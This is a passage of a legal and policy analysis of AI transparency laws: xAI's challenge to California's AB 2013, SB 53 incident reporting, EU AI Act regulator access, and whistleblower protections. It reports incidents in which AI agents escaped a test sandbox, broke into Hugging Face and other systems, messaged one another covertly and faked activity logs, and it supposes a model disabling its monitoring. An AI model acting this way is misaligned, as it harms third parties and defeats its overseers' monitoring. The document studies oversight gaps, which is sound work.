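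The day after suing, xAI posted a short summary that it said gave away no secrets, but it feared that California would demand more. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company said that a fuller summary would reveal where it gets its data, how much it has and how it cleans the data. It gave the example of a developer that trains a model on legal material from court websites and less obvious ones. A competitor that learned the names of the less obvious websites could collect the same material and catch up.

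CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. That may be unfair to those people, but it does not defeat xAI's legal claim, because a selection of data can be a trade secret even if each item belongs to someone else.

### The takings claim

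xAI argued that publishing a trade secret is always a taking, or a "per se" taking in legal terms, because it destroys the owner's right to exclude others. For this it relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about union organisers' access to farms. The difficulty is that publication destroyed the same right in *Monsanto*, and the Court still asked what the company could reasonably have expected. Musser thinks only one per se rule matters much for trade secrets, the rule against eliminating all of a property's economic value.

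As a fallback, xAI argued that AB 2013 fails the balancing test used in *Monsanto*. It said it had started investing in its datasets in early 2023, before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024. It also argued that disclosure would destroy its advantage over competitors, who would benefit far more than consumers, and that California offered no compensation.

According to Popular AI, California responds in the appeal that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

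On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he rejected the state's argument that xAI had no standing to sue, because the company had complied only in part and the state would not rule out enforcement. He also accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described the AI industry in general. It had not alleged that it used datasets nobody else had, that its datasets were unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

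Companies can ask to file such details under seal, so xAI might have been able to provide them without revealing the secrets it wanted to protect. Because the claim failed at this first step, the judge did not have to decide whether publishing a real secret would have been a taking.

### The compelled speech claim

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which extends to companies and to statements of fact. When a law dictates what someone says, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and fits it closely. Few laws survive this test. Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, defined most narrowly as speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement.

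xAI asked for strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates the content of its statements. It added that the exemptions favour some purposes over others, and that legislators wanted to influence what models say by exposing data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It also argued that the law would fail an easier test, because consumers judge a model by its performance and learn little from a list of datasets. California replied that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people compare systems and work out where a model's biases or limitations might come from.

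PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a product. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He found that the phrase about biases came from a labour federation's advocacy, not from the statute or a legislator. He also found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But there was too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success.

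### The vagueness claim

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" and that a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages. The law's list of twelve topics is also not exhaustive, so a developer that covered all of them might still not comply.

The judge was not persuaded that the law was too vague. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and courts in the western states do not consider a list vague just because it is open-ended. He left some questions for later, such as whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others, because xAI had not alleged that it ran any.

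xAI's complaint about length is reasonable, but it sits awkwardly with the company's takings claim. If nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, it is hard to show that the law requires trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries instead of suing. If California accepts those, xAI would have to explain why its own summary must reveal more.

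### The appeal

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a victory for xAI would not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

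Outside groups have filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label. It wants the court to use a more lenient test than Judge Bernal did, from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. That test allows states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are justified and not unduly burdensome. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed a similar brief (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). xAI replies that the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to correct misleading advertisements.

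At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for the state because consumers are curious about almost everything. xAI suggested in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in another case, that shoppers would love to know how Rolex sets its prices and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs.

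That other case, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, could change the law that governs xAI's appeal. Drug companies are challenging an Oregon law that makes them report why they raised certain prices. Oregon may publish the reports, but it may include trade secrets only if doing so serves the public interest. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the law 2–1. It treated the reports as commercial speech and held that companies in a "highly regulated" industry lack reasonable expectations of secrecy. The companies asked the Supreme Court to review both points. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government whether it should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

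### If a law required safety evidence

Suppose California ordered the fictional developer Larkfield to publish its full test report. Larkfield would have a stronger takings claim than xAI because it could point to a specific figure, the weight of its training bonus, and explain how a competitor would use it. If the law required it to disclose only the rate of dangerous behaviour, its claim would be weak, since the Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that sales lost because a product proves harmful are not the loss of a trade secret.

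The public interest in disclosure would also be stronger under a law on safety tests. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not require developers "to alert the public to risks or dangers". It also told the court that test reports from developers or outside certifiers are far more useful to consumers than raw data. Both points would work against a company that challenged a law on safety tests. Musser adds that governments sometimes owe no compensation for property they take in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. He thinks a duty to share safety testing procedures is arguably an extension of these principles. However, Massachusetts lost when it tried to publish cigarette ingredients, even though it also had a public health purpose.

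Safety evidence can include both facts and judgments, which complicates the First Amendment analysis. "In 41 of 500 coding tasks the model switched off its monitoring logs" is a fact, but experts may dispute a judgment such as "the model poses a low risk of catastrophe", so it might not count as "purely factual and uncontroversial". In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation policies. A state is therefore probably safer asking for measurements than for opinions about them. It may also benefit from a footnote in xAI's Supreme Court brief, in which the company concedes that health and safety warnings may fall under the lenient test.

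For most safety evidence, the compelled-speech claim is a greater threat to disclosure than the takings claim. SB 53's redaction clause reduces the takings risk but does little about compelled speech, because a developer that removes every trade secret still has to write the report. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's speech arguments, if courts accepted them, would call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection.

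### Evidence from before and after a disclosure law

The expectations test can produce different answers for the same company. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced. It released Grok-2 in August 2024, while the bill was in the legislature, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after Newsom signed it. AB 2013 covers all four. xAI's claim of surprise is strongest for Grok-1 and weak for data it gathered for Grok-4, although that model may also rely on datasets from 2023. When a company created the secret should matter more than when it released the product.

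Even for Grok-1, the claim is uncertain. xAI bases its expectation of secrecy on federal and state trade secret laws. Those laws prohibit misappropriation, but they do not guarantee that a legislature will never require publication. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Monsanto about its oldest data. But xAI had better reason than Monsanto to expect secrecy. Monsanto had given those data to a regulator, in an industry that governments had supervised for decades, while xAI kept its datasets to itself, and few American laws dealt specifically with AI in 2023.

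Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 requiring developers to publish their safety tests in full. Larkfield can argue that it had no warning when it trained and tested a model in 2024, but it cannot say the same of a model it trains in 2028, because it will know the terms before spending the money. It could still object that a state cannot abolish property rights just by announcing its plans in advance, particularly when the state gives the company nothing in return.

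The Oregon ruling would help California answer that objection if courts came to regard AI as highly regulated. The reasoning is somewhat circular, because a state could weaken companies' property rights by passing more regulations. xAI warned the Supreme Court that the same approach would put Coca-Cola's formula at risk.

SB 53 has already put developers on notice that they must publish summaries of safety tests. If California later withdrew its permission to redact trade secrets, a company could compare its position to Monsanto's under the confidentiality guarantee in force from 1972 to 1978. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 permits redaction without guaranteeing that the permission will last.

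### How serious the takings obstacle is

Musser takes the obstacle seriously because AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets while legislators increasingly regulate AI by requiring transparency. He expects some future law to require enough detail to threaten real secrets, and there are too few precedents to predict the result. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), commenting on the Oregon case, goes further and holds that mandatory disclosure can require the government to pay fair market value.

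Sokhansanj is less worried about compelled disclosure. He thinks retroactivity is a real point in xAI's favour, but he doubts that high-level summaries reveal anything valuable and describes redaction clauses like SB 53's as a safeguard.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Sokhansanj mainly assesses AB 2013 while Musser considers stricter future laws. Musser also thinks most current proposals are too general to reveal trade secrets. The constitutional obstacle looks manageable for laws that require test results or allow redaction, but it is serious for a law with Hattingh's public-interest exception, which could force companies to publish genuine trade secrets.

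### Drafting laws to reduce the risk

The simplest precaution is to ask for summaries instead of details, which has protected AB 2013 so far, but readers may learn little from them. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. A similar summary of Larkfield's tests might state only that the company had checked for loss of control. Legislators could avoid this by requiring specific results but not methods, which would also make the requirements harder to attack as vague.

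A state can instead make disclosure a condition of some benefit, as the federal government did when it registered pesticides. According to Musser, some scholars think a company has no valid takings claim over information it submits in exchange for a benefit if the government never promised to keep that information secret. Others reply that the government may not make a company give up constitutional rights to get a licence. The approach is also harder to use for AI models because there is no American licence for them. The benefit would probably have to be something a company can do without, such as the protection from lawsuits in the federal liability proposal that Hattingh discusses.

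Compensation deals with takings claims most directly, but it does not cure a First Amendment violation. Musser suggests arbitration, with courts as a last resort, as in the pesticide law. But arbitrators would have to put a price on a secret that no one has ever sold, such as the name of Larkfield's failed remedy. A state might also avoid using its disclosure powers if each use could require a large payment.

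Confidential filing avoids most of the takings problem, since a secret that only officials see keeps its value. It may also help with compelled speech, because Judge Bernal distinguished reports to the government from statements that a company must make directly to the public. But filing with the state does not rule out a compelled speech challenge, since the law in *X Corp.* also required reports to officials. Oregon requires filing, and the state decides whether disclosure serves the public interest before it publishes any trade secret. xAI itself contrasted AB 2013 with laws that require a decision about each disclosure, so a company would find it harder to attack an AI law that requires such decisions.

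Musser also suggests relying less on disclosure. A state could set a maximum rate at which a model may disable its monitoring and punish developers whose models exceed it, without making them publish anything. This would avoid both constitutional claims, but legislators would have to choose the rate, and officials would still need access to developers' tests to know whether they had complied.

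## Confidential reports and regulators' access to company evidence, 2025 and 2026

Under confidential regulator access, a government can require a company to show unpublished safety evidence to a public authority, which must keep it secret. The company keeps its trade secrets, and the authority can ask for details that no company would publish. However, the public has to trust officials to understand the evidence and act on it.

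As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring such reports in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The first serious test of the Californian and European rules came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

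### A report's path through SB 53

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

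In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that the first three require actual harm, which they call an exceptionally high bar for a basic, inexpensive report.

Suppose the fictional developer Larkfield discovers on 4 March 2026 that a copy of its model switched off logging on the company's main cluster the day before. The event injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. Larkfield would have to decide whether switching off a log counts as deception, and whether the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it answers yes to both, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of the discovery, by 19 March. Otherwise, it has no duty to report, and no official checks the decision.

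If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The report can be very short. According to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Larkfield would not have to attach its logs. It could amend the report if it learned more, but would not have to. The office must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand further documents. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the office may choose whether to review those reports.

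The office or the Attorney General may pass Larkfield's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include foreign governments or other AI developers, even though another developer might be running a model with the same fault. Journalists cannot get the report through a records request because SB 53 exempts it from the California Public Records Act.

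From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Because so few companies train frontier models, a detailed description of an incident could identify the developer, so the office may publish little more than totals. Until the first report appears, outsiders have no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

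The office can also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal rule instead, even if that meant sending nothing to the state. As of September 2026, the United States had no general federal rule of this kind, according to Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026) in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

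### Summaries of internal-use risks

Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The page on the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not list the number of summaries the office has received.

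An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments. Amendments in September 2025 replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025). The amendments also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, and dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030.

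Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected. They said quarterly reports were unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the state. The security concern is reasonable, because an agency that collects risk assessments from every leading developer is an attractive target. To reduce that risk, SB 53 limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The groups also complained that a company may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, but the initial report is short and can be amended, which largely addresses the problem.

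The limits on access also make the summaries harder to use. The clause that lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government does not mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict such sharing, because the summaries may contain early signs of a national security threat that a state agency lacks the expertise and authority to handle.

They also warn that a duty to report assessments can discourage companies from doing good ones, unless the law sets a minimum standard. SB 53 sets almost no such standard, so Larkfield could study the logging problem for one afternoon and send the state a summary of that work.

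### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power to request information. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data.

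Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, try to provoke failures, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

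The Commission can request any further information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

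The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It can also fine a provider for withholding access to a model or giving incomplete information. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

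Most leading developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report on the risks it found, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. It must publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The published summary of a model report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The company may remove "sensitive commercial information", a looser term than "trade secrets", and unlike SB 53, the Code does not require it to describe and justify each redaction.

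EU regulators therefore receive more evidence than California's do, but the Code guarantees the public less than California's SB 53 does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* also contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. In practice, Europeans can read whatever the largest developers publish to comply with SB 53.

### Does Article 78 protect secrets too well?

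Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers.

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that companies can use this article to obstruct regulators. He says regulators have to meet a demanding standard that the Act never defines, while a company can often delay them just by asserting that a document is confidential. The Act also has no special procedure or time limit for settling such disputes, so a company could redact its documents and wait for the regulator to challenge the redactions.

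Gauci relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a secret credit-scoring method. The court held that a company cannot use trade secrecy as a blanket reason for refusing to explain an automated decision. A court or supervisory authority has to see the disputed information and weigh the interests case by case. The judgment interprets data protection law, so it supports Gauci's argument by analogy but does not settle how Article 78 works.

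The main reply is that confidentiality makes deep access possible. A company would have good reason to fight a request for source code if officials might publish it, but it loses much less by showing the code to officials who must keep it secret. Gauci accepts this. He thinks the Act should distinguish more clearly between disclosure to the public and disclosure to regulators, and should make disclosure to regulators easier to enforce. Under his proposal, companies would have 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If they failed, the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

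His criticism is weaker for the largest AI models than for AI systems in general. Article 78 restricts what officials may request and disclose, but it gives providers no right to withhold trade secrets from them, and the Commission can now fine a provider for an incomplete answer. A dispute over what is "strictly necessary" could still take a long time. For example, if the AI Office asked for the design of Larkfield's training bonus, Larkfield could reply that the rates of dangerous behaviour before and after the change were enough to assess the risk.

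Confidentiality can also hide the regulator's mistakes. If the AI Office read an alarming report and did nothing, the public could not find out. The EU's medicines regulator eventually dealt with a similar problem by publishing the clinical reports it based its decisions on, but the AI Act has no comparable programme for safety evaluations.

### Voluntary testing by government institutes

The British and American governments also see unpublished evidence through agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, so a company can decide which models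 and records to share.

Companies have sometimes shared a lot of information with government institutes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given the British institute versions of its models without the usual refusals, along with unpublished information about its safeguards. It also credited CAISI with finding security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic described similar work with both institutes. A quick private report was probably the best way to handle flaws like these, because publishing them before the fix would have helped attackers.

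The institutes publish some of their findings. In late 2024 they released joint reports on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. According to the Claude report, publicly known methods defeated the model's safeguards in most of the American tests. Earlier that year, the British institute had published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. The results showed what current models could do, but customers could not tell which company's model had performed badly.

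In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the models' weights. An agency that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and the evaluation suggests that agencies have more freedom to publish without that dependence. However, American policy towards Chinese AI may explain the report's tone just as well.

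Testing a model also does not give an institute the developer's incident records. An institute could find that a model is good at breaking out of a test environment without learning that copies of it had already done so inside the company.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to Pho's article for Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

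Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. KQED reports that the campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible.

According to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The breach had caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the category for deceptive models could have applied.

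Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the incident arguably fell into this category, but they were not certain. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but it was not yet clear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI. The test was designed to reveal hacking skills, not deception, so the exclusion for tests probably did not apply. A materially increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest element to show, because the breach itself had done limited damage.

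The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the first condition easier to meet but do not settle the question of catastrophic risk. The office did not change its view and told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

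The sequence of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law. A developer has no duty to report until it establishes that a model was deceptive and that the risk has increased, but officials may need a report to investigate those questions. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws have the same weakness.

A report under SB 53 would have added little in this case. OpenAI's public statement already contained more than the law requires, and the company published a technical report in August. That report showed that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and that its agents had accessed other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI chose when to publish and what to include. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a group of small technology companies, observed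 that almost everything known about the breach came from the company responsible for it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had to ask OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study.

Other American laws cover only some of the consequences of such a breach. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company misrepresents how safe its product is. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if none of these laws applies. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation of the hack, which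 may give the state access to records that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to submit.

### Europe's first requests for information

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exclusion probably put the breach outside the reporting duty. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians take the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), but warn that future incidents may escape the rule.

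OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, so that model's involvement strengthens the case for reporting. But OpenAI attributed most of the attack on Hugging Face to the unreleased model. If the duty depends on which model was involved, a developer might have to report a break-in by a model on sale but not an identical break-in, with the same damage, by a stronger model that only its staff can use.

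After OpenAI's report, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and the break-ins by Claude models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the requests on 14 October. They concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office acted because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

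In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions: how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter that month urged the Commission to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The Commission had announced none of these by late November.

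The Commission asks about much more than the four items in a Californian incident report, and companies risk a fine for incomplete answers. This is an advantage of the European system. Outsiders cannot yet judge how well it works, because they know about the requests mainly from officials' descriptions.

### The Medicare portal and incidents that outsiders found

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

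SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because nothing suggests that the breach injured anyone, and an increased risk of catastrophe would be as hard to show as in the Hugging Face case. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the law's list of recipients would not have let the office send it directly to the Australian government. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify others, which was of little use here because the Australian authorities did not know about the intrusion. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but the Commission would first have needed a report, and no filing about the portal is publicly known.

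Outsiders found two other incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. In the first, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to message one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Researchers traced the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, notes that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

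Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. The Next Web, again citing Reuters, wrote on 7 September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's confirmation makes it likely that a report exists, and both accounts could be true if OpenAI filed it only after the press exposed the incident.

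The date matters because the AI Act requires providers to report without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents on the wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

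The other case involved RubyGems, an online software registry. In September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. The law is vague enough that this reading may be defensible. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is correct, there may also have been nothing serious to report.

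OpenAI then began to disclose more. In September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 published cases by mid-October, most from May or June. No law clearly required OpenAI to publish these details, which also show how many incidents had occurred in the spring before officials or the public heard about them.

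### The channels compared

| Channel | Who sees what | Who can compel disclosure | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services sees a short description and may pass it to other officials | The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report | Anonymised totals from 2027 |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Staff of the same office with a need to know see a summary of each assessment | The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that sends nothing | Nothing |
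| EU AI Act | The AI Office can see documentation, incident reports, the model and its source code | The Commission can fine the provider | Under the Code, a summary that the company writes |
| UK and US testing | The institutes see the models and records that a company agrees to share | Nobody | Whatever an institute chooses to release within the terms of its access |

A company remains free to publish its own evidence in every case, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

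### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what officials could learn from an incident. A developer would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of its safeguards. The Hugging Face breach meets all three descriptions. To limit the burden, developers could send a brief notice first and report most events periodically. Officials would get the power to investigate the serious ones.

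A wider reporting duty would produce many more reports. Officials could miss an important one among dozens of trivial ones, so they would need technical staff to sort them. California's legislative analysts expected SB 53's existing duties to cost the Office of Emergency Services perhaps a few million dollars a year. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California still has to make, and concludes that the state must ensure it receives enough detail about serious incidents.

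In November 2026, a California state report written with advice from four outside experts recommended broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Legislature would have to pass laws to enact most of these recommendations.

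Broader reporting would still depend on the developer noticing the incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report anything. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office caught the agents on the German wiki. Independent testing could help, but only if the testers can examine a developer's internal logs as well as its models.

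## Employee protections since 2025 and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Employees sometimes know about a dangerous incident that their company has missed or decided not to report. Until 2025, American law generally protected employees who reported such dangers only if they suspected the company had broken the law. In California, SB 53 now protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationally. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. These laws mainly protect reports to officials and managers. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and two of them say the company cited their contact with outside safety organisations as the reason.

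### Who can use SB 53, and for which dangers

The employee provisions of California's SB 53 are in the state's Labor Code and apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to have to publish test results. They protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". At the fictional developer Larkfield, the staff who test models would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the servers and notices that a model has switched off its logs probably would not.

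California's AI law does not cover contractors, although earlier versions of the bill did. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Excluding contractors leaves a gap because developers hire outside specialists to attack their models before release, and those specialists may be the first to see a failure.

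A covered employee can report either of two things. The first is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The threshold, as in the publication rules, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold as too high. A Larkfield tester who expected the model to disable monitoring at a few customers' offices would have to explain how that could lead to harm on this scale.

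The second is a violation of SB 53 itself, which is often easier to show. If Larkfield promises a test in its framework and then skips it, an employee can report the omission without predicting how many people it might harm.

This second ground also makes older laws more useful. Because a violation of SB 53 is a violation of law, the federal trade secret immunity in section 1833(b) covers an employee who confidentially reports a suspected violation to an official. The general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, also applies, and SB 53 confirms that employees outside SB 53's own narrow definition can use that statute. The server engineer at Larkfield therefore has some protection when reporting a skipped test, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

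### Recipients, contracts and trade secrets under SB 53

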